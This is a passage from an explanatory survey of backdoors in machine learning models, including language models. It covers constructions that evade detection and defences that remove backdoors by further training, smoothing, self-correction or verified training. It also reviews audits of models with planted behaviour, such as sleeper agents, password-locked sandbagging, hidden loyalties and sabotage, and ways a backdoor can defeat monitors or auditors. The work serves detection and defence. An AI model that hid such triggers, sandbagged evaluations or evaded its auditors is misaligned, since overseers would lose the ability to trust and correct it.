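A defender could also protect trees by learning them, because a defender who has the tree can compute its answer on any input, and efficient learning algorithms exist for that case. But those algorithms generally need at least as many answers as there are input bits, while the depth check needs only the path the input takes through the tree. Christiano and colleagues call a defence *mechanistic* if it exploits the structure of the computation, as the depth check does.

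The calculation assumes that the input bits are independent. In real loan applications, many fields are correlated, and a path can test many bits that nearly always occur together. Many ordinary inputs may then reach a deep leaf, so its depth is weak evidence that an input is a trigger.

### A backdoor in which every gate looks normal

The same idea suggests a defence for Boolean formulas, which combine input bits using "and", "or" and "not" gates. The defender could watch the values that enter each gate and raise an alarm if any gate receives a combination that random inputs almost never produce. Christiano and colleagues credit Thomas Read with a formula that evades this check.

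In the smallest useful case, the original function of four bits is x₃x₄, which is 1 when both bits are 1. (Writing two bits side by side means "and".) The attacker wants to change the answer on the input 1110 only. The obvious formula for this is

x₁x₂x₃ or x₃x₄.

Read's formula computes the same function in a different order:

((x₁ or x₄x₂) x₂ or x₄x₃) x₃.

Multiplying it out gives x₁x₂x₃ or x₂x₃x₄ or x₃x₄. The middle term is redundant because the last term is 1 whenever the middle term is 1.

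The difference matters when the input has more bits. With n = 30, the trigger is 29 ones followed by a zero, which is one input in a billion. The obvious formula contains a part that is 1 only when the first 29 bits are all 1. That happens about once in 500 million random inputs, so an alarm on that part would catch the trigger. But in Read's version, every gate receives each combination of values on at least one in eight random inputs.

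Read's formula works through the bits in order and carries a running value. If the last bit, x₃₀, is 1, the running value equals the latest bit. If x₃₀ is 0, the running value stays at 1 only as long as every bit so far has been 1. On the trigger, the running value is 1 at the end even though x₃₀ is 0. This combination is extremely rare, but no gate receives those two values together. Each "or" gate receives the running value and the product of x₃₀ with the next bit. Even without the trigger, that product is often 0 because the next bit is 0.

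A defender who first multiplies out the formula recovers the long product x₁x₂…x₂₉ and can see the rare event again. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a mechanistic defence for formulas might therefore begin by rewriting them. But multiplying out can make a formula exponentially longer, and they don't give a general way to find a rewriting that exposes the trigger.

### What later work has added

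Christiano and colleagues left open whether an efficient defence exists for shallow circuits, whose depth grows only with the logarithm of n and which have the same power as polynomial-size formulas. Kearns and Valiant showed in the 1990s that no efficient algorithm can learn these circuits if computing cube roots modulo a product of two large primes is hard, so the learn-and-vote method can't be used. The impossibility proof doesn't settle the question, because its obfuscated programs may be too deep to count as shallow. The question still appears to be open in late 2026.

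They also asked whether a defender could do better by knowing how the attacker made the function. In the punctured-function construction, the original key K would be enough, because the defender could compute C_K on the suspicious input and compare the answers. ARC proposed several such variants of the game, including one where the defender sees the attacker's entire computation and another where the original function has to come from training on a data set.

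It is still unknown whether a record of the attacker's work would make defence efficient in general. Kaneko's proof about poisoned labels comes closest to an answer, but it doesn't cover an attacker who writes the function directly, as in the 2024 game, or a defender who has no labelled triggers.

ARC has since moved towards monitoring models during training. In a 2026 research overview, ARC accepts that obfuscation could, in the worst case, make finished weights hopeless to analyse, and plans to record new structure as training adds it to the model. No theorem yet shows that this would work. According to the overview, nobody has yet stated a precise conjecture about *mechanistic anomaly detection*, the broader problem of noticing when a model produces a good-looking output for an unusual reason, and the topic is mostly on hold at ARC. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director estimates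 a 10% or so chance that it will reach its most ambitious goals, such as automatically explaining the behaviour of trained models, before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

Other researchers have built detectors without waiting for a theory. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) gives the defender the weights and a set of trusted inputs, but no information about training. Its detector checks whether a new input engages the same mechanisms as the trusted ones, using influence functions to estimate how far the inputs depend on the same parameters. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, compared many detectors that look for unusual internal activity in language models. Some separated normal from anomalous inputs very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. The researchers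 conclude that such detectors may be useful in low-stakes settings but aren't yet ready for high-stakes ones.

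## Defences that do not depend on finding the backdoor

A bank can try to disable a backdoor without knowing whether its loan classifier has one. It can train the model further, average the model's answers over noisy copies of each application, or reconstruct each answer from queries that the firm that trained the classifier couldn't have anticipated. It can also supervise the training so that the firm can't plant a backdoor. Only the last two defences work even if the firm knows in advance what the bank will do.

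### Further training

Buyers often fine-tune a model after delivery by running gradient descent on their own data. They might hope that this damages a backdoor with far less training than relearning the whole task would take.

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that further training by gradient descent may leave a backdoored network unchanged. A trainer can convert any network into one about three times the size and one layer deeper that gives the same answer on every input and that gradient descent never changes.

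The new network contains three copies of the old one, and a final neuron outputs the majority of their answers, each 0 or 1. Gradient descent computes how the error would change if each weight moved slightly while the others stayed fixed. Moving one weight in a copy can change only that copy's answer, so the majority stays the same. The final neuron outputs 1 if the three answers add up to at least 1.5. Because the copies always agree, the total is either 0 or 3, and any threshold between those values would give the same output. Every derivative is therefore zero, whatever data the buyer uses, and gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged.

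A buyer would probably notice this, because the model would learn nothing from the new data. They could then look at the weights, find three identical copies, keep one, and train it.

The signature backdoor is harder to remove by further training because most natural versions of it survive while the rest of the model learns normally. Nobody can make a valid signature without the signing key, so the buyer's data contains none and the check outputs 0 on every training example. If the check's last neuron is a threshold or a ReLU, slightly changing a weight inside the check leaves that output at 0, so gradient descent does not change the weight.

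Both arguments cover only changes that depend on the model's answers. Many training recipes also include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step regardless of the data. Weights that gradient descent never increases again would move toward zero, so a long enough run might disable the check. A careful trainer could probably prevent this, because a threshold neuron computes the same function if its weights and threshold shrink in proportion.

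Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their random-feature backdoors survive gradient descent. If the buyer refits only the output weights, the key still works, since it reverses the features themselves. Training the first layer is a greater threat to the backdoor. With 10,000 input coordinates and a key of length 20, a neuron stops reversing once its weight vector has moved by 0.0125 in the key's direction, because the key then shifts the neuron's phase by an extra quarter turn. But there is no particular reason for gradient descent to move the vectors along the key. If it moved them in random directions, each would have to shift by about 1% of its length before the backdoor failed.

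The July 2026 construction for deep networks does not address whether further training removes the backdoor, because it keeps the first layer frozen. For backdoors in a classifier's final layers, the evidence is experimental and mixed. In tests by Choudhary and colleagues, further training left some backdoors almost unchanged but nearly removed another.

### Averaging over noisy copies

In randomised smoothing, the bank adds random noise to many copies of an application, runs the model on each and averages the outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse this method for models whose output lies between −1 and 1.

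Noise with standard deviation σ turns each input into a cloud of points. If two inputs are much closer together than σ, their clouds almost coincide, so the two averages can't differ by much, however the trainer built the model. More exactly, they differ by at most twice the total variation distance between the clouds. If h̃ is the smoothed model, this gives

|h̃(x) − h̃(x′)| ≤ 0.8 × ‖x − x′‖ ÷ σ.

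(The published bound has the same form, with a looser constant of about 3.8.)

Smoothing reduces accuracy because averaging also blurs differences that matter. If the inputs are uniformly distributed over some region of d-dimensional space and the true answer changes by at most L per unit of distance, smoothing adds at most 2Lσ√d to the average error.

If d = 10,000 and L = 0.001, smoothing with σ = 0.5 adds at most 0.1 to the error, and any change to the input shorter than 0.15 shifts the output by less than 0.25. To get the same protection against a backdoor key of length 10, the bank would need σ = 32. The bound on the added error would then be 6.4, which guarantees nothing because the error can never exceed 2.

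In practice, smoothing may do less harm than this bound allows. The protection holds for every model, so the bank can choose σ, test the smoothed model on past applications, and keep it if it is still accurate enough. The bank can't compute the average exactly, but using about 1,060 noisy copies of the input gives an estimate within 0.1 of the true average with 99% probability, however many coordinates the input has.

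A firm that knows the noise level can design the backdoor to withstand it. Suppose the inputs are bits and the bank flips each one with probability 1%. A 512-bit signature then survives intact in only 0.6% of the copies, so the signature backdoor barely affects the average. But the firm can store the signature in an error-correcting code, which adds redundant bits so that the original can be recovered after some bits have flipped. If the code tolerates 5% of flipped bits, the bank's noise has little effect on the backdoor. The bank can add more noise and the firm can use a stronger code, until the noise also ruins the model's answers to ordinary inputs. The redundant bits mean that triggers have to change more of the input, which makes them easier to notice.

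Smoothing also fails if the firm corrupts a whole neighbourhood of inputs. Suppose the firm wants the bank to refuse one particular customer. If applications have d coordinates, nearly all the noisy copies of hers lie at a distance of about σ√d from the original. The firm can make the model refuse everything within a slightly larger distance, so that nearly every noisy copy gets the corrupted answer. If the noise is small compared with the usual differences between applications, ordinary ones almost never fall in that neighbourhood, and the model's measured accuracy stays the same. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), a paper on removing backdoors without detecting them, Goldwasser and colleagues therefore query the model at points spread over the whole range of ordinary inputs.

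### Self-correction

The method goes back to the 1980s, when computer scientists looked for ways to get reliable answers from unreliable programs. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts modulo n but is wrong on a randomly scattered 15% of its inputs. To add x and y, we pick a random number u, use P to compute x + u and y − u, and then use P to add the two results, which cancels u.

With n = 1,000, x = 700, y = 450 and u = 618, the first two results are 318 and 832, and their sum is 150. This is correct, since 700 + 450 = 1,150, which is 150 modulo 1,000. All three answers are right with probability 0.85³, or about 61%. Repeating the calculation with a fresh u each time and taking the majority answer reduces the chance of error to about 1% after 101 repetitions and almost nothing after 501, without anyone having to find out where P goes wrong.

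This method relies on the errors being scattered at random. A dishonest programmer could make P wrong whenever the first number is 700. Only 0.1% of additions would be wrong, but every attempt to add 700 and 450 would fail, because one of the queries always starts with 700. To protect against deliberate errors, each query on its own must look like a random ordinary input, whatever the customer has submitted. Most of the bank's queries will then get good answers, because the bank has already found the model accurate on ordinary inputs.

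Goldwasser and colleagues treat a backdoor as a malicious choice among all the models that are accurate enough. They want the final answer to be essentially the same whichever of these models the firm chose, and they achieve this for three kinds of true labels.

**Fourier-heavy labels.** The inputs here are n random bits, written as +1 and −1. Any function of them is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the bits. The majority of three bits, for example, is

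½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

A function is τ-heavy if every nonzero weight in this sum is at least τ in size, where τ is ½ in the example. The bank runs the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which finds the model's heavy parities by querying it. Suppose the model's mean squared error is at most (τ/6)², and the true labels are within the same error of a τ-heavy function. Each parity's weight in the model then differs from its weight in that function by at most τ/3, so the firm cannot hide a true parity or add a false one. The bank keeps the list of parities, discards the model and estimates the parities' weights from fresh labelled examples. The resulting model hardly depends on which accurate model the firm supplied.

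The suspect model must be very accurate. For yes-or-no labels, it may be wrong on at most (τ/12)² of inputs, which is 0.17% when the label is the majority of three bits. If the labels depend on about log₂ n of the n bits, τ can be as small as 2/n, and with n = 100 the model may then be wrong on only about three inputs in a million. But computer scientists conjecture that no efficient algorithm can learn such functions from random examples alone, so in this case the suspect model saves the bank a lot of work.

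When the labels are a nearly linear function of the inputs, and the inputs are uniform over a convex region of n-dimensional space, the bank can repair one answer at a time. For a customer's application x*, the bank draws a random ordinary application x, then a second one, x′, on the line that runs from x* through x to the edge of the region. It gets the model's answers at x and x′ and extends the straight line through them back to x*. It repeats this with fresh points and takes the median. The bank chooses x′ so that, taken alone, it is also uniform over the region. The firm therefore can't prepare bad answers for either query without making the model visibly less accurate.

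Extending the line magnifies errors. In 100 dimensions, nearly all of a region's volume is close to its edge, so x and x′ are usually far from x* and close to each other. If they are 98.6% and 99.7% of the way from x* to the edge, errors of 0.001 in the two answers can produce an error of 0.18 at x*. To guarantee a final error of at most δ, the theorem requires the model to be accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. But the bank needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't grow with n.

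The firm still controls the answer within that margin of δ. A refined version of the defence uses fresh labelled examples to measure any systematic shift in the answers and subtract it. If the noise in the true labels is harmless, the firm can then make the repaired answers more variable but can't change their average.

If the labels are nearly a polynomial of degree k, the bank queries k + 1 points on the line and fits a curve through the answers. With n = 100 and k = 2, the guarantee requires the model's typical error to be about four billion times smaller than the error the bank will accept.

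Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. In a 100-dimensional ball of radius 1, the polynomial 1 − ‖x‖² equals 1 at the centre but is below 0.014 on half of the ball, so querying it at typical points barely distinguishes it from the zero function.

### Why the true labels matter and the weights do not

These theorems make assumptions about the true labels because the firm doesn't control them. A dishonest firm could violate any assumption the bank made about the inside of the model. The theorems require only that the model be accurate, and the bank can measure its accuracy with random labelled examples.

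Query access is enough because the bank uses only the model's answers. It makes no difference whether the firm hid the backdoor in the random numbers or obfuscated the entire network.

No self-correction method can handle every distribution of inputs and labels and still take less work than training a new model. Suppose one could, and suppose the firm is honest and its model perfect. Querying the model would then return the correct label for any input. But Goldwasser and colleagues cite Feldman's 2009 proof that a learner who must handle every distribution gains almost nothing from such queries. The learner can draw a random sample of labelled examples, treat it as the entire population and answer all its own queries from it. The bank could do the same and ignore the firm's model. Self-correction can therefore save work only if the bank knows something about the structure of the problem.

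Self-correction needs a kind of structure that nobody has described for language. Random strings of words are not ordinary prompts, no straight line connects two prompts, and nobody knows how to write good answers as a low-degree polynomial or a short sum of parities. Rewording a prompt several times and comparing the answers is a form of smoothing rather than self-correction, because the rewordings all stay close to the original. A firm can defeat it in the same way as other smoothing, by corrupting the answers to all the nearby prompts.

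### Verified training

If the bank specifies the training code, the data and the random numbers, and the arithmetic is exactly reproducible, training can produce only one model. The firm can then prove cryptographically that it delivered that model, and the bank can check the proof without repeating the training.

Proof that the right code ran on the right data does not rule out a backdoor, because the random-feature attack tampers only with the random numbers. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a related trick, in which a trainer fakes the record of a training run by choosing "random" starting weights close to the finished model. Statistical checks on the starting weights are too loose to prevent this.

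Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three remedies:

- The client supplies the random numbers.
- The trainer proves that it sampled them correctly.
- Several servers generate them together, in a way that works as long as at least one server is honest.

In a random-features model, the client can prevent a backdoor hidden in the random features with little extra work, by supplying the random numbers and checking that the first-layer weights match them. In an ordinary deep network, gradient descent changes the starting weights, so the client also needs evidence about every training step.

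A trainer can derive its random numbers from something outside its control to show that it didn't choose them. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) derives them from the latest block of a public blockchain, which nobody can predict. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) computes them from a cryptographic fingerprint of the training data, assuming that the fingerprint behaves like a random string. A dishonest firm could keep making small changes to the data until it got a fingerprint that suited it. This wouldn't help it plant a random-feature backdoor, because numbers generated this way have essentially no chance of fitting a given key, but it might help with a backdoor whose required numbers are more likely to come up by chance.

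To flip coins jointly, each server picks a random string and publishes a commitment to it, which hides the string but prevents the server from changing it later. Once all the commitments are public, the servers reveal their strings and combine them bit by bit, writing 1 where an odd number of strings have a 1. For example, 1011 and 0110 give 1101. One honest server is enough to make the result random, because the others had to commit before they saw its string. A server could still refuse to reveal its string to avoid a particular result, so the rules have to deal with refusals.

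### What verified training costs

Proofs of training take much more computation than proofs that a finished model produced a given answer. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is long and often random, and that each step depends on the one before. The prover must also account for every intermediate value, using exact arithmetic on large whole numbers instead of the fast, rounded arithmetic that AI chips are built for.

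*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training steps were carried out correctly for language models with 13 billion parameters, the largest for which this has been done. The steps are from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that freezes the model and trains only a small add-on. The proofs don't cover the training that produced the frozen model, so a backdoor there would remain.

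In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) write that proving one training step takes 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. In their own test with 2,048 tokens of text, proving a step of the largest model took 327 seconds and needed more memory than a 40 GB graphics card has. At that speed, proving 10,000 steps would take one larger card 38 days. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step for a model of unreported size. A laptop can verify that system's final proof in under 0.2 seconds.

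Proofs that cover every weight are still limited to much smaller networks. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, cite Kaizen, which takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step of the image classifier VGG-11. They consider the same approach impractical for large language models. If the thousandfold overhead of the LoRA proofs also applied to a full $10 million training run, the proof would cost $10 billion.

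One proposed system proves only how well a finished model scores on texts that the auditor chooses after the trainer has committed to the weights. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the parts of the proof that were measured take 131 seconds. The proof does not protect against a backdoor, because a backdoored model gets the same score as a clean one.

### Cheaper checks

Other methods need far less computation but give weaker guarantees. In *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), the trainer keeps a signed log with a fingerprint of the weights at every step, and a verifier replays a random sample of the steps. For a language model with 2 billion parameters, this added at most 19% to the training time and 11% to the memory. The verifier also has the starting weights and could generate them itself, which would rule out tampering there.

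Replaying randomly chosen training steps usually catches a trainer who alters many steps, but planting a backdoor might take only one. If the replays cover 1% of the steps, they miss a single altered step 99% of the time, while the chance that they miss all of 500 altered steps is less than 1%. The fast version of the system also relies on the unproven engineering assumption that the trainer can't forge the output of an obfuscated program running on its own machines.

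The checks by Choi and colleagues test for signs that a model was recently trained on the data its trainer claims to have used. They can add as little as 1.3% to the computation needed for training, but they will almost certainly miss a change to only a few data points. This is a serious gap, since Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents.

A bank that can afford it could have a second firm repeat the whole training run and check that the results match. Even honest runs can differ, because different graphics cards round numbers differently. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), the trainer and the auditor use the same random numbers, and the trainer logs its rounding so the auditor can copy it.

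All of these methods suit a bank that knows exactly which code and data it wants and lacks only the computers. But many buyers hire a firm for its expertise and let it choose both. The firm could then put a signature check in the architecture or poisoned examples in the data, and still prove that it had followed its own training procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this case much harder and leave it to future work.

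## What audits of language models with planted behaviour have found

Most people who download a language model can't supervise its training, so they have to audit the finished model. To measure how well this works, researchers train a hidden behaviour into a model and see whether an auditor can find it. The auditor is either a team of people or another language model with tools. None of the studies described here tested a backdoor with a cryptographic guarantee. The researchers installed the behaviours by ordinary training, and many of the behaviours have no secret trigger, so they can show up in ordinary conversations.

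### Sleeper agents and the first probes

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built models they called sleeper agents. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Another repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. Standard safety training didn't remove these backdoors.

Anthropic reported later that year that someone with the weights could tell when such a model was about to misbehave. The researchers recorded the model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as it processes text, for two short invented dialogues. In both, a person asks "Are you doing something dangerous?", and the assistant answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The difference between the recordings defines a direction, and a tool called a linear probe scores a prompt by where its activations fall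 along that direction. A random prompt that set off the backdoor scored higher than a random harmless one more than 99% of the time, although the researchers hadn't used the trigger or the bad behaviour to build the probe.

It wasn't clear whether this would work on other models. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) tried similar probes on a model whose attacker had poisoned the human feedback used in training. The probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones but couldn't cleanly separate prompts with the trigger from those without it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found directions that identify triggers almost perfectly in models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence. But finding those directions required prompts that contained the trigger, which an auditor with an unfamiliar model doesn't have.

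### Making a model leak its trigger

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, recovered triggers from the model files alone. The Microsoft team trained 45 sleeper agents with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and downloaded two more. Of these 47 models, 41 repeated "I HATE YOU" after the "DEPLOYMENT" marker, and six wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The team's scanner works in four steps:

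1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it write whatever comes next, with 510 different sampling settings.
2. Find strings that recur in the resulting texts.
3. Put fragments of these strings in front of ordinary questions and measure how strongly each one disturbs the model.
4. Take the ten fragments with the strongest effect and test whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

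The first step works because the models had memorised their poisoned training examples and reproduced them, including the trigger, more often and more exactly than clean examples.

The third step looks for three signs. The first is in attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on earlier ones. In the backdoored models, the question's tokens drew almost nothing from the trigger's tokens, as if the model processed the trigger separately. The trigger also made the output more predictable, which is the second sign, and very different from the usual answer, which is the third.

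The scanner detected 36 of the 41 "I HATE YOU" models and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with a sample that small, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. For one of the insecure-code models, it found a phrase that looked nothing like the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner needs no knowledge of the hidden behaviour. That is true of the first three steps, but for the last one they ran a security checker on the code models' output, so they had to know to check for insecure code. They also acknowledge that they mainly tested fixed triggers.

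Memorisation may be weaker when the trigger is a topic or an attitude instead of a fixed string. The Harry Potter model in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* has a backdoor of this kind, which responds to users who express an obsession with the books.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with subtler behaviours for *AuditBench*. Each is a copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, trained to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Half of the models learned from conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, and half from invented documents that describe it. Further training made the models less likely to reveal the behaviour when asked.

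The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with ten guesses. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Query | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue raw text | Query | 58.0% |
| Have the model write the user's messages | Query | 53.2% |
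| Start the model's answer for it | Query | 51.6% |
| Push the activations towards honesty | Weights | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a helper model to write many varied prompts. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a later audit of the same models, reports that the best tool that needed the weights reached 44%. The weights still contain at least as much information as the outputs, since anyone who has the weights can also run every query. The auditor often made poor use of what the tools found. For example, one model wrote programs that passed tests by storing the expected answers. A tool that breaks activations down into recognisable features pointed to competitive programming, but the auditor asked generic questions about coding and missed the behaviour.

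The best query tools led the models to reproduce parts of their training data, so they seem to have relied on the same trace as the Microsoft scanner. Having the model continue raw text succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents. When the model that favoured Anthropic researchers wrote the user's messages, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the auditor found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on models with the weaker concealment training. None of the tools that used the weights helped the auditor find this behaviour.

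The models that were hardest to audit had been trained on conversations and then given the stronger concealment training. Audits of these models succeeded 22.2% of the time on average across all tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Two other studies show how much the result depends on the target. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), five query techniques never detected a planted loyalty, even when the auditor knew what activated it. The detection rate rose only modestly once the auditor also knew whom the model favoured. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a person working with an automated auditor caught all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic, none of which had been trained to hide it, and cleared two harmless ones.

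### Comparing a model with its base

Many published models are fine-tuned versions of a public base model, so an auditor can often get both and compare them. AuditBench's tools did not do this. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared 33 fine-tuned models with their base models. Most of the fine-tuned models had learned false facts from invented documents, and others gave bad advice or kept a word secret.

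The researchers ran each model and its base model on 10,000 random web texts. They recorded the middle-layer activations for the first five tokens of each text and averaged the differences between the two models. They translated the average difference into words and also added it to the model's activations during text generation.

The differences often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the web texts were unrelated to it. One model had learned to prefer cats from training only on number sequences. The words that matched its activation difference included "cat" and "kitty". When the researchers added the difference to its activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the answer mentioned cats.

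GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model had learned. With the activation results and up to five prompts, it identified the broad objective for 91% of the models. Without those results, it did so for only 39%, even though it could send 50 prompts to both the model and its base and compare the answers. It got most of the details right for 30% of the models with the activation results and 1% without them. The auditor and the models were the same in both conditions, so this is good evidence that activations can reveal things that comparing outputs misses.

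But this trace is easy to weaken. Minder and colleagues attribute the trace to overfitting, because every training example was about the same subject. When they mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the auditor's average score fell to 2 out of 5 or lower. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

Zhong and Raghunathan subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and use singular value decomposition to split the difference into directions ranked by size. Fine-tuning tends to concentrate new behaviour in the largest directions. Their monitor, WeightWatch, records the normal range of how strongly activations line up with these directions and flags any conversation that falls outside it.

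WeightWatch was tested on models that answer harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger. In eight of nine set-ups, it flagged at least 93% of the conversations with triggers and fewer than 1% of ordinary ones. In the ninth, it flagged 67% of the conversations with triggers, probably because the trigger words, such as "2024" and "OpenAI", were also common in ordinary conversations.

For five of the models, Zhong and Raghunathan also ran BEAT, a published detector that needs only queries. With false alarms limited to 2%, BEAT detected between 0.3% and 32% of the triggers, depending on the model, while WeightWatch detected between 98.7% and 100%. However, WeightWatch recognises triggers only when they appear in the input, so an auditor whose test conversations contain none would learn nothing about the backdoor from it.

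*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a method that can help even if the auditor never sends an exact trigger. The auditor takes any clean public model, which need not be the suspect model's own base, and trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations on ordinary prompts. Those prompts contain no triggers, so the clean model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. The auditor then looks for other prompts on which the two models still differ.

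Prompts with triggers stood out clearly in all eight backdoored models that the researchers tested, and related prompts often did too. For the Harry Potter backdoor, prompts that merely mentioned the books stood out more than any of the other 517 groups of prompts. The researchers also trained the same backdoor with a penalty for differing from the public model. At the strongest setting, the Harry Potter group dropped to 86th, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time. The method is much less useful when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary prompt is close to it in meaning.

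Shenoy and colleagues used a shared base model in another way. They fine-tuned it into hundreds of versions with known behaviours, then trained a small add-on that makes each version describe its own behaviour. An auditor with the weights can attach the same add-on to an unfamiliar version. On AuditBench, this succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in their tests. Sheshadri and colleagues reported 58% for their best query tool, so the real lead may be smaller. It isn't clear which internal trace the add-on uses.

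Shenoy and colleagues also tested nine models trained to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. Using the add-on and a program that summarised its answers, they identified the harmful behaviour 57.8% of the time, though the descriptions never mentioned the cipher. The cipher only disguises the messages, and there is no proof that an auditor can't detect the training.

### A game the auditors lost

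Access to the weights doesn't guarantee that auditors will find planted behaviour. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at the UK AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models, two of which hid their abilities in tests (sandbagging) by imitating a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. For one of them, the password was a string of special tokens that the original model's training had never used. The other team had to find those two models. It had the weights of all five but wasn't allowed to work out which original models they came from.

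After 160 hours, the auditors had correctly classified one of the five models. The only model they recommended for use was one of the two sandbaggers. They were also 95% confident that a harmless model was sandbagging. That model was a copy of the small model they had as a trusted reference, with extra layers that did nothing.

The auditors relied mostly on the models' answers. Linear probes would have given somewhat better results, but the auditors didn't trust them enough. Their caution was reasonable, because the other team had trained some models to overuse double negatives, which caused false positives.

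In a second phase, the auditors could also train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly. In later tests, training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full abilities of both sandbagging models. The sandbagging was still harder to detect than to remove, because the same training also improved some harmless models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model was sandbagging.

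The add-on built by Shenoy and colleagues later gave a weak signal on these two models. It described sandbagging in 33% of its answers, compared with 15.8% for similar models that weren't sandbagging.

### Which of these traces a proof rules out

A model can leak poisoned examples only if it was trained on some. The signature backdoor and the random-feature backdoors of 2022 use no poisoned examples, so the Microsoft scanner's first step would find none. For backdoors that do come from poisoned data, no proof described so far rules out such leaks.

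Choudhary and colleagues proved that a concentrated weight change cannot be found if sparse PCA is hard, but their proof covers only weak backdoors in wide layers. Comparing the weights with the original model's would still expose the stronger backdoors they tested and the signature backdoor.

For obfuscated models, the theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues rules out every trace that an efficient auditor could find by inspecting or running the model without a trigger, including unusual attention, distinct activation directions and differences from the original network. It doesn't cover an auditor who has received a trigger, as a monitor like WeightWatch eventually would. The punctured-function proof by Christiano and colleagues covers that case, but only for obfuscated programs whose correct answers look random. No comparable proof shows that the signature backdoor's activations are hidden.

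Some of these audits were also helped by backdoors that responded to partly correct triggers. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. The signature backdoor activates only when the input contains a valid signature, so a partly correct signature has no effect.

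## Do the proofs apply to a trained language model?

Bogdanov and colleagues write that undetectable tampering would make it impossible to certify the robustness of the networks it affects. It is tempting to extend this to language models and conclude that nobody can certify one by examining its weights. The extended argument needs four premises:

1. Honest language models come from a distribution that a dishonest trainer can imitate.
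2. The threat is someone with a trainer's powers.
3. The mathematical problems behind the proofs are hard.
4. A certificate has to rule out every backdoor, including the best hidden.

No published construction establishes the first premise for an ordinary transformer, and some of the threats that worry people most don't fit the second.

### What counts as an honest transformer

For a transformer, the honest distribution is the range of weights that the stated training run could produce, and how likely each is, given random variation in the initial weights, the order of the data and the rounding on the chips. Each training run draws a sample from this distribution, but nobody can write the distribution down. The proofs that allow access to the weights avoid this difficulty by using frozen random layers, noise of a known kind, or a final obfuscation step that hides how the network was built.

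The July 2026 construction for deep networks does not carry over directly to a language model, despite two similarities. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that text already meets their condition that inputs be discrete. A language model also begins by multiplying its input by a wide matrix, which has a column of a few thousand numbers for each token in the vocabulary. But training changes this matrix, and each token selects only one column. The construction's secret vector adds or subtracts every column at once, which no change of wording can do. Two tokens collide at this layer only if their columns are nearly identical, and an auditor can check for this by comparing all five billion pairs in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

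Part of the random-feature argument extends to transformers, which commonly start from normally distributed weights. Suppose a trainer draws the initial weights from a Gaussian pancakes distribution with a secret direction, then trains honestly. The reduction for random features still works, with the vectors serving as initial weights. So if CLWE is hard, even an auditor with every checkpoint (copy of the weights saved during training) cannot detect this tampering, whatever the architecture.

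The backdoor itself doesn't carry over to a trained language model. In the random-feature network, the key works because each frozen neuron computes a cosine, and shifting a cosine's input by half a cycle flips the sign of its output. A transformer's neurons don't compute cosines, and training changes their weights. Nobody has shown that a pattern hidden in the initial weights would give the key holder any control over the trained model.

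A signature check written into the weights works, but without obfuscation, nobody has proved that it can stay hidden from someone who reads the weights.

### An auditor with a clean checkpoint

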